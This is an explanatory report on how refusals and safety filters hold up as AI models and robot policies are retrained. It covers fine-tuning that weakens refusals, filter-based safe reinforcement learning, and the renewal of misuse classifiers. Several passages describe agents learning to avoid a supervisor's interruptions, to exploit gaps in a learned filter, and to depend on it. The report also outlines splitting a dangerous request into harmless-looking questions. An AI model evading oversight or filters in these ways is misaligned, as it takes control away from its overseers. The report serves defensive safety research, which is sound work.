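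"Masked" is therefore a fair description of what happens to the model's recognition of harm, but some of the signal just before the answer does seem to disappear. New probes trained on the weakened versions recovered only 67% of the original separation at that point. Recognition may also weaken a little, since the separation at the end of the request fell to 84% of its original level when the requests came from sources the probes had not trained on. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Using a different method, *DataShield* (2026) similarly found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable inside the model after harmless fine-tuning, while the model's tendency to comply increased.

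Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, tried to restore refusals in two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The larger model, based on Llama, gave harmful answers to 29% of requests in one test set and 33% in another. Adding demonstrations of safe behaviour to the prompt cut these rates to 1% and 17% without changing the model's weights, but it also lowered the model's score on the maths benchmark GSM8K from 88% to 77%.

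This trade-off suggested that reasoning was suppressing refusal. The researchers tested this by removing neurons that mattered for reasoning but not for safety examples, and the models gave harmful answers clearly less often. Removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. The result fits masking, but Li and colleagues also note that these models did not start from safety-trained ones. The refusals that appeared may therefore have come from pretraining or from the imitated answers, rather than from earlier safety training that reasoning had masked.

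If refusals are only masked, repairing them should take much less work than teaching them again. Li and colleagues' repair, SafeReAct, trains a small set of added weights in a few layers. It moves the model's activations on harmful prompts towards those of the copy without reasoning neurons, while keeping its activations on reasoning problems the same. The method needs no written refusals, and about 1,000 reasoning examples were enough to preserve the activations on reasoning problems. In tests on four reasoning models, it improved safety without reducing reasoning performance. But the repaired refusals may be as easy to train away as the original ones, so developers would have to check them again after the next round of training.

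### Replaying safety data

A common defence is to mix safety examples into the later training, so that the model is still trained to refuse while it learns something else. However, people who fine-tune someone else's model often lack the original safety data, because few developers release it. Fang and colleagues solve this with generative replay, in which the model writes its own safety questions and answers them. A second model checks the answers, and the researchers correct the unsafe ones instead of discarding them, because those are the cases where the model most needs training.

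They tested the method on four models and five harmless tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the training data. The table gives the average share of harmful answers after training. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | No safety data | With BeaverTails | With Aegis | With generative replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 0.95% | 14.01% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 31.60% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
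| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 42.21% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 43.42% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

Replay helped every model, though Qwen2.5 and Mistral still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the requests. BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse, so a developer can't assume that a dataset will help just because it is described as safety data. OLMo-2 is the only one of the four models whose safety data is public. For that model, replay worked about as well as the original safety examples, which gave a harmful-answer rate of 0.60%.

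Including safety examples usually lowered task accuracy by less than one percentage point. Mistral's accuracy fell further, from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of pronouns and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. Developers also have to generate and check the examples, which replace a tenth of the task data when the training budget is fixed.

The model may also begin to refuse harmless requests, which measuring accuracy and harmful answers doesn't reveal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured these refusals while teaching models that had only been pretrained to refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate answers to 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. On one test, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, but the model's refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 6.0% to 59.6%.

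The training method made a large difference. When the safety examples included written reasoning about why a request was or wasn't harmful, harmful requests succeeded 6.7% of the time, but the model also refused 42.8% of harmless ones. For Gemma-2-9B, the same method reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.1% to 7.9% with almost no unnecessary refusals. These figures describe the effects of first training refusals into a model. Maintaining them by replaying a small share of the examples may cause fewer unnecessary refusals.

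### Holding the refusal in place

Developers can also penalize changes to the refusal itself. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, propose a defence called SafeHold, which adds two terms to the training loss:

loss = task loss + 0.6 × anchor + 1.0 × refusal path

Both terms use the same eight harmful prompts throughout training. The anchor measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer have moved from the original model's. The refusal path measures how poorly the model predicts each token of a complete stock refusal.

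The second term matters because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. Tian and colleagues looked at 68 requests for which a weakened model had a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 of starting its answer with a refusal. In 52 cases it went on to write harmful content. A company that checks only the opening words would overestimate how much of the model's refusal behavior had survived.

SafeHold's main tests used deliberately harmful training data. Across five models and three collections of harmful coding requests, the requests succeeded on average 52.0% of the time with the original models, 95.1% after training without the defence and 23.1% after training with it. The defended models refused only 2.7% of harmless requests and solved 48.4% of problems on a standard coding test, compared with 38.2% for the undefended models. SafeHold would probably help less with ordinary fine-tuning, which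 weakens refusals less than harmful data does.

*RefusalGuard* provides more direct evidence about ordinary training. Its method preserves the internal structure associated with refusal while the model learns. Models fine-tuned this way on GSM8K stayed much safer than those given standard fine-tuning, and their mathematics scores were competitive.

SafeHold adds eight short sequences to every training step, and it works only if the provider controls the training. It also needs careful tuning. For one coding model, harmful requests succeeded 34.8% of the time at the standard weight on the refusal path, 69.7% at half that weight, and 59.2% at double.

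### Making safety part of the objective

The defences so far protect a refusal from an objective that ignores it. Developers can instead include safety in the objective, so that the model no longer depends on a layer added afterwards. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with a method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. During reinforcement learning, one model scores each answer's helpfulness, h, and another scores its safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

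reward = h × s

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and an answer that gives general information without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. If the reward were instead the sum of the scores, the dangerous answer would get 1.0, not far below the refusal's 1.2.

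The researchers wanted to replace refusals that depend too heavily on a request's wording. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details about igniting fireworks material when asked neutrally, but refused when a request for the same details sounded more suspicious. The researchers trained two otherwise matching models, one with the older refusal method and one with safe-completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts based on ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completions model was safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, about as safe on openly malicious requests, and more helpful overall.

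The method requires detailed rules about which answers are safe and two scoring models that apply them well. If the safety model wrongly gives a dangerous answer a score of 1, that answer earns the full reward, and training can reinforce it just as it reinforces harmful answers that a classifier misses. The protection also lasts only as long as safety remains in the objective. A customer who later fine-tunes the model on ordinary instructions, without the safety score, is again training over behaviour that the new objective doesn't reward. The experiment compared two finished models, so it doesn't show whether safe-completions would survive such fine-tuning better than refusals do.

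## Safety filters that hold while a control policy improves

Control engineering offers the strongest case that a wrapper can stay effective, because a safety filter checks how an action would affect the machine, regardless of which version of the policy produced it.

### The safe set and the perfect filter

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter using the safe set, which is the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the safe set. Let a be the action that the policy proposes in state s, and φ(s, a) the action that the robot carries out. A perfect filter meets two conditions everywhere in the safe set:

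- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

For a classifier, these conditions would mean a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero.

In a small example grid, a robot moves from the start to the goal one cell up, down, left or right at a time. It fails if it enters a cliff cell. If it steps on the ice, it slides over the cliff whatever it does next.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
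|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| Middle row | floor | floor | ice | floor |
| Bottom row | start | cliff | cliff | goal |

A robot on the ice hasn't failed yet but can no longer avoid failing, so the ice is outside the safe set, along with the two cliff cells. The perfect filter therefore has to block moves onto the ice as well as moves over the cliff. Suppose it replaces each blocked move with a move up, or with staying put if there is no cell above. The shortest safe route takes seven moves and passes through the top row.

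### What the theorem guarantees

Oh and colleagues proved three results about reinforcement learning behind a perfect filter. The first is that the robot never leaves the safe set during training, whatever policies the training produces. The second is that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges behind the filter, because the filter never changes and so acts as a fixed part of the environment.

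The third result concerns performance:

best return behind the filter = best return of any policy that never fails

The return is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The proof uses the two conditions: the robot always carries out a safe action, and it carries out the policy's proposed action whenever that action is safe. Choosing among all proposals therefore gives the policy the same options as choosing among only the safe actions. If training with the filter gets within a small amount ε of the best possible return, the policy and filter together are also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

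In the grid, training behind the filter can find a seven-move route, and no safe policy can do better. A stricter filter that kept the robot at least one cell away from the ice would also prevent every fall, but it would block the third cell of the top row, so the robot could never reach the goal. The second condition rules out filters like this.

The safety result does not depend on the learning algorithm, so it covers repeated retraining. Developers could change the reward, the algorithm or the size of the network, and the robot would stay safe as long as its physics and the definition of failure stayed the same. The performance result is weaker in practice because it describes where training ends up if the algorithm works, but not how long that takes.

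### Tests with simulated cars

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated car tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public set of robot tasks. In the first, the car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the second, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. The car's sensor readings had 40 dimensions in the first task and 72 in the second. Exact methods for computing the safe set become impractical beyond about six dimensions, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fallback controller and an estimate of how safe each state is.

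They built two filters from these parts. The first simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. With this filter, the car committed no violations in any of five training runs on either task. The second filter used only the learned safety estimate. It let some violations through, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. One ended an episode after a violation, and the other trained the policy to stay within a limit on violations.

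Policies trained with either filter matched or beat the standard methods on the task itself. On the circle, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time on driving that ended at the wall.

The difference between the two filters matters for other wrappers. The filter with no violations could simulate the consequences of each action and had a simple test of safety, since a stopped car can't hit anything. The other filter was a learned model with errors from its training, so it is much more like an output classifier.

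A learned filter may also encounter unfamiliar states as the policy improves. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method that keeps training the filter alongside the policy. The method retains old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe behaviour so that the filter continues to detect them. The theorem requires a fixed filter, so it doesn't cover this method.

### How text classifiers differ

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the environment doesn't change, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. It also requires bounded rewards and some technical conditions. If these assumptions held for a text classifier, developers could keep retraining a language model behind it indefinitely.

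The hardest condition to satisfy is that a perfect filter exists. A filter needs an agreed boundary around the safe set it protects. Engineers can agree to define a collision as a distance below zero, but people disagree about which texts are harmful, and the same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner. A classifier also makes systematic errors, and a policy can learn to exploit them during training if they earn reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

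Even on robots, accurate predictions don't guarantee a perfect filter. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looked ahead with an exact simulator. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But in one combination the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of episodes were still unsafe. As the title suggests, a filter that predicts a bad outcome must still find a better action.

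It is reasonable to assume a constant environment for a robot whose weight, motors and surroundings stay much the same. But a chatbot's environment includes its users, who rephrase their requests when the classifier blocks them. The harm a text can do also changes as new software flaws or drugs appear.

A robot can easily start in the safe set by beginning each episode at rest and away from obstacles. In a conversation, the equivalent would be a point from which the system can still prevent harm. Suppose a user splits a dangerous procedure into five harmless-looking questions, and the classifier recognizes the danger only at the fifth. Blocking the last answer may be too late if the first four gave away most of the procedure. In that case, the conversation left the safe set before anything visibly went wrong, as the robot on the ice did.

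Another difference, which the assumptions don't mention, is that a crash often ruins the robot's task, so the original objective already discourages crashes to some extent, whereas a harmful answer may be exactly what the user asked for.

### Policies that depend on their filter

The theorem covers the policy and filter together, and the policy alone may be dangerous. In the second cell of the grid's middle row, the robot goes up if it proposes to go up. If it proposes to go right onto the ice or down over the cliff, the filter sends it up instead. All three proposals lead to the same cell and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safe one. A policy that picks among them at random will propose a fatal move two times out of three, which becomes apparent only when someone removes the filter.

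In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They use the term "action aliasing" for when many unsafe proposals map to a single safe action and earn the same reward, however far each was from being safe.

The opposite happened in some of the music simulations, where the base model learned the re-ranker's correction. Those models trained on what users had heard. A policy behind a filter often trains instead on its proposed action paired with the result of the action the filter substituted, so a dangerous proposal gets credit for a safe outcome.

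Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight. The path extended slightly beyond the area where the drone was allowed to fly, so following it perfectly would break the rules. They trained some policies without a filter and others behind one, with a penalty on the size of the filter's corrections:

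reward = tracking reward − α × (proposed action − safe action)²

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how well the drone followed the path, with a maximum score of 250.

| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
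| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the policy relied on the filter so heavily that it could hardly fly without it. With a strong penalty, it no longer depended on the filter for tracking, though it tracked slightly worse when α was 100. Stronger penalties also led to fewer safety violations with the filter off, but every policy still broke the limits at least some of the time.

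The filter was still very useful in training. Policies trained without a filter or penalties broke the limits in 82.8% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for those trained with the filter. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had relaxed the filter's limits slightly so that it could always find a solution.

A policy's dependence on its filter does no harm while a perfect filter stays in place, but it makes an imperfect filter more dangerous. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the policy proposes something unsafe in 0.1% of steps, one step in a million is unsafe. If the policy has come to rely on the filter and proposes something unsafe in 30% of steps, 300 steps in a million are unsafe. In the leak-rate formula, p has risen 300-fold while r has stayed the same, so checking only the filter's accuracy would not reveal the increase.

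### Teaching a policy to act safely by itself

The size of a correction is a crude measure of danger. Changing a car's steering by five degrees matters little in an empty car park and a great deal beside a wall at high speed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, instead measure how much more dangerous the next state would have been without the filter:

imaginary cost = danger after the proposed action − danger after the filter's action

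Training then limits the largest imaginary cost in each episode. Sun and colleagues proved that if a policy never incurs this cost during an episode, it would have followed the same safe path without the filter. In simulations, the robots had no violations in training and almost none when the researchers tested them with the filter off. On one task, the method led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction. The method needs a model that predicts the next state, but only during training.

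Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, give the clearest example of a policy depending on its filter and the most complete remedy. They trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles, behind a filter that prevented collisions. When they removed the filter, a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, collided in 98.3% of episodes.

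They identified two causes. Aliasing led the method to overrate unsafe actions, and the filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contained hardly any examples of how to escape one.

Their remedy addresses each cause separately. The policy learns only from actions that the robots carried out, so an unsafe proposal never gets credit for a safe result. In a second step, which they call distillation, the researchers generate artificial near-collisions, run the filter on each, and train the policy to copy the filter's actions. The table shows the results without a filter for the original team and for a team of 16 that the policies had not trained with.

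| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

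Learning from executed actions eliminated most collisions in the original team but did not help in a crowd, where only distillation worked. Robots using a rival method that relied on penalties, including one for interventions, still collided in 44.0% of episodes with three robots, and only 11.4% of the robots reached their goals. Penalties that worked for a single drone may therefore not be enough in a crowded space.

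When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings. Policies that saw the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. The researchers also flew teams of three and five small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

They also proved a limit on how far small errors can add up. The filter lets a robot approach an obstacle's safety margin at a speed of at most α times its distance from the margin (α here is a different constant from the penalty strength). If the policy never exceeds that speed by more than ν, then

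intrusion into the margin ≤ ν / α

With α at 2 per second and ν at 0.1 metres per second, the robot never gets more than five centimetres into the margin. The proof applies to robots whose policy sets velocity directly. For robots whose policy sets acceleration, like those in the table, the researchers relied on tests.

A policy that no longer needs its filter has learned the filter's corrections, but its safety now depends on its weights, as a trained refusal does. Later training on the task alone could erode that safety. There is a hint of this in the experiments by Gadipudi and colleagues. When they gave the task reward more weight relative to distillation, up to 97.9% of robots reached their goals and three-robot teams still had no collisions, but collisions became more common in larger teams. Developers who plan to keep retraining a policy would be safer keeping the filter too.

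### Training with the filter or adding it later

Adding a filter to a finished policy can disrupt it. In the drone experiment, this lowered the tracking score of a policy trained without the filter from 222.1 to 200.2. The policy may repeatedly issue commands that would cross a limit while the filter blocks them, which makes the motion jerky. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes a related problem in robots that learn by copying demonstrations. One common type of filter often pushed the robots into situations that the demonstrations had not covered, and they struggled to recover. A filter that slowed the robot but kept it on its planned path had a 51% higher task success rate.

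In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the advantage of training with the filter in a game between two four-legged robots. Each tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers extended the theorem on performance to such games, showing that if both players have perfect filters and training reaches an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy.

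In simulation, the policy trained behind a learned filter won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Wu and colleagues then added the same filter to four policies trained without it. The share of games without violations rose by 3 to 22 percentage points, but win rates rose or fell by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four policies by 10 to 22 points. The researchers attribute the difference to policies learning to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics it rarely has to override.

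With the learned filter, one game in ten still involved a violation. Training behind the filter doesn't seem to have made its errors more common, however, since the four policies that had never trained with it had safe rates of 84% to 92% once it was added. This is encouraging, but a violation lost the game immediately, so the policies had no incentive to exploit the filter's mistakes. A language model would have that incentive if harmful answers that got past its filter earned more reward.

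### Interruptions and what an agent learns

Sometimes the filter is a person with a stop button. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely interruptible agents*, asked whether a learning agent would learn to avoid being stopped. An agent that expects reward from the interrupted task may learn to disable the button. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it learns to do in the long run, so that it neither prevents nor seeks them.

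The answer depends on a detail of the learning algorithm. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor, worth 10 points, or a long one, worth 8. At the entrance to the short corridor, a supervisor turns it back half the time, and it then earns nothing. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values a step by the reward it brings plus the value of the best action available next:

value = reward + γ × value of the best next action

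Here γ discounts later rewards, and the example sets it to 1. The best action at the entrance is to go on, which is worth 10, so the robot keeps choosing the short corridor. The interruptions don't affect its estimate, because turning back is a different action with its own value.

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the next action that the robot actually takes:

value = reward + γ × value of the next action taken

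Standard Sarsa learns from the action the robot actually takes, even when the supervisor chose it. In the short corridor, the supervisor makes the robot turn back half the time, so that corridor is worth only 5 on average. The robot therefore learns to take the long corridor, away from the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified version learns from the action the robot's own policy would have chosen, even if the supervisor overrode it, so the short corridor is again worth 10.

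Q-learning is unaffected only if the robot can still try each action often enough. If the supervisor turned the robot back every time, it would never learn what is at the end of the corridor.

Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including safety filters. They proved that Q-learning, if it converges, learns the policy that would be best if nothing changed the agent's actions. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep those that earn the most reward, take the changes into account. An agent trained this way can earn more by moving to places where the rule changes its actions less often, or by choosing actions that the rule doesn't change. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes unmodified Sarsa as trying to disable the off-switch.

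These results seem to conflict with the finding that robots do better when they learn to work with their filter. An agent that ignores its filter has no reason to evade it, but it may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. An agent that adapts to its filter wastes less effort, and if the filter is perfect, it can adapt only by acting safely. But if the filter has gaps or an off-switch that the agent can reach, the agent can also learn to use those.

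Language models, unlike Q-learning agents, probably adapt their behavior to interruptions, because developers usually train them on the total reward for a whole answer.

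## Renewing classifiers with each model release

A company that releases a new language model every few months has to keep renewing its classifiers, because each release may change what the model writes, what people ask it for and how much damage a harmful answer could do if the classifiers miss it. A robot's safety filter, by contrast, can stay in place for years if the robot and its surroundings stay much the same.

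### What a renewal involves

Renewing a classifier starts with fresh test data, because a test set from an older model measures recall only on that model's outputs. To measure a recall of about 95% to within two percentage points, a company needs roughly 460 labelled harmful outputs from the new model. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 190,000 harmless outputs, but these are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

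If recall has fallen, the company retrains the classifier on new examples and then sets a new threshold, because the retrained classifier will score outputs differently. The tests on updated models showed that a probe may also need a new threshold or realigned activations.

Before release, the company should test the classifier and the model together, because some faults appear only in a combined test. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the classifier flagged harmful answers correctly, but an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

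### How timing affects recall

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a classifier's recall is 95% just after each renewal and then halves every 60 days. If the company renews it every T days, then

average recall = 95% × (1 − 2^(−T/60)) / (0.693 × T/60)

| Time between renewals | Recall just before renewal | Average recall | Average share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 80% | 87% | 13% |
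| 30 days | 67% | 80% | 20% |
| 60 days | 48% | 69% | 31% |
| 90 days | 34% | 59% | 41% |
| 180 days | 12% | 40% | 60% |

Renewing classifiers every 30 days instead of every 180 cuts the average leak rate by two-thirds, provided harmful outputs stay equally common. Renewing every 15 days instead of every 30 doubles the work but raises recall by only seven percentage points.

A halving every 60 days is faster than the drift in most of the moderation studies, and a real decline may not be smooth. The detectors of machine-written abstracts performed almost as well as before on text from some new models but missed nearly all the text from others. Suppose instead that a company releases a model every 90 days, and that recall drops from 95% to 60% on release day and stays there until the next renewal. If the company renews the classifier 30 days after each release, average recall is still 83%,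 but for those 30 days the classifier misses eight times as much harm as it does at 95% recall. Renewing it just before each release takes the same number of renewals and avoids those 30 days of lower recall.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of its classifiers. The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and the researchers add paraphrases and translations for variety. They then fine-tune language models into classifiers on this data. In the 2025 version, one classifier checked the prompt, while another scored the answer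 after every token and could stop it midway.

With this design, much of the work of renewing the classifiers is editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining. Sharma and colleagues reported that a model guarded by the classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the same model without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

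Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system much cheaper. An activation probe checks every exchange between user and model. If its score is high enough, a text classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran this system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the system with three other designs from the same paper.

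| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and answer checked separately | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

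Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The clearest gain from the probe was therefore a reduction in computing. If the older design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

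The gain in safety is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, about ten months of full-time work for one person, and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Repeating a test of this size for every release takes many people working in parallel and could still miss a moderate loss of recall.

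### What a new model changes

Only the probe in this system is tied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a different model needs a new or repaired probe. Anthropic can keep the text classifier as long as it still works on the new model's output.

A company doesn't have to collect all the training data again for a new model, because it can run stored conversations through that model to get new activations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues did this for Reflection AI's model Beam in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). They trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages, including some from conversations that other models had produced. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. The probe reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6%,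 though it ran on an extra processor. Reflection AI would have to rebuild or repair the probe for its next model.

Anthropic's combined score makes the threshold for sending exchanges to the text classifier and the threshold for refusing them depend on each other, so Anthropic has to check both after replacing the probe. If an update raised every probe score by one point, the final scores would rise by 0.55 and the system would refuse more harmless exchanges. If the update lowered the probe scores, fewer exchanges would reach the text classifier, and it couldn't flag any harmful ones that weren't sent to it.

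In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is quick to repeat for a new model, but it controls only false alarms, and measuring recall still requires harmful examples. A company also can't run a background trial on live traffic for a new model until it has released that model to at least some users.

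### Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues show that renewing a classifier depends heavily on choosing the right test data. One standard type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of harmful requests in short prompts but 88% of those in very long prompts full of code. If a new model accepts longer prompts, or users send it more of them, a probe that passed all its old tests could miss many harmful requests.

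Training the same type of probe on long prompts as well cut the share of harmful requests it missed in them to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A company that builds a new probe for every model would face that expense each time. A redesigned probe instead looks for the most suspicious short stretch of a prompt, so that harmless text around it doesn't dilute the signal. Trained only on short prompts, this probe missed 3% of harmful requests in long ones.

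The researchers set the threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. The false alarm rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, so wrongly flagging another 0.1% of ordinary prompts was as bad as missing another 1% of attacks. It also counted 25 times as much as the false alarm rate on harmless questions about computer security. They chose these weights because attacks are rare in real traffic and they wanted almost no ordinary users to be affected.

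On the test sets, the redesigned probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to classify the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the estimates are uncertain. Google used these findings when it added probes to Gemini.

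### Complaints of over-blocking

A renewed classifier can also block too much. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with an updated classifier, users of its programming tool complained that it blocked harmless work, including prompts in Russian and teaching material on computer security. SC Media reported more than 30 such complaints in April 2026. Developers can't calculate a false-positive rate from these complaints, but they can use them to choose which kinds of harmless requests to add to the next test set.

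Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The company made this margin much larger than for any earlier model and also blocked almost all questions about biology. A less capable Claude model answers the blocked requests instead.

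Anthropic then retrained two of the classifiers within two months, with opposite effects on users. In June, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests, as well as research requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests were passed to a weaker model.

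The better biology classifier arrived 59 days after the model's release. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it started with a classifier that was too strict. As a result, the wait for the better classifier mainly affected people with harmless questions, rather than letting more harmful content through.

The August announcement doesn't report recall, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a looser boundary. When Meta raised its thresholds in 2025, outsiders could at least do a rough check using its prevalence figures.

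Complaints also led Anthropic to make one hidden safeguard visible. Fable 5 had been silently downgrading some requests for help with developing advanced AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it would tell users whenever this happened. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and quicker to release. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Making safeguards visible slows each renewal, but it lets users report mistakes they would otherwise never notice.

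Another option is to vary strictness by user. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals access to models with less blocking. It has had three levels since October 2026. This reduces false alarms for the people most affected by them without lowering recall for everyone else, as long as Anthropic can tell who should have access.

### When more capable models need better filters

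A classifier can become inadequate without losing accuracy. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful requests, and a new model makes the answer to each missed request ten times as dangerous. To keep the expected harm the same, the classifier must miss no more than 0.5%. If the company can't improve the classifier in time, it can lower its blocking threshold and accept more false alarms.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, its report on testing the model, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for the safeguards because of the model's greater hacking ability. It also said the safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

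In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger measure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring.

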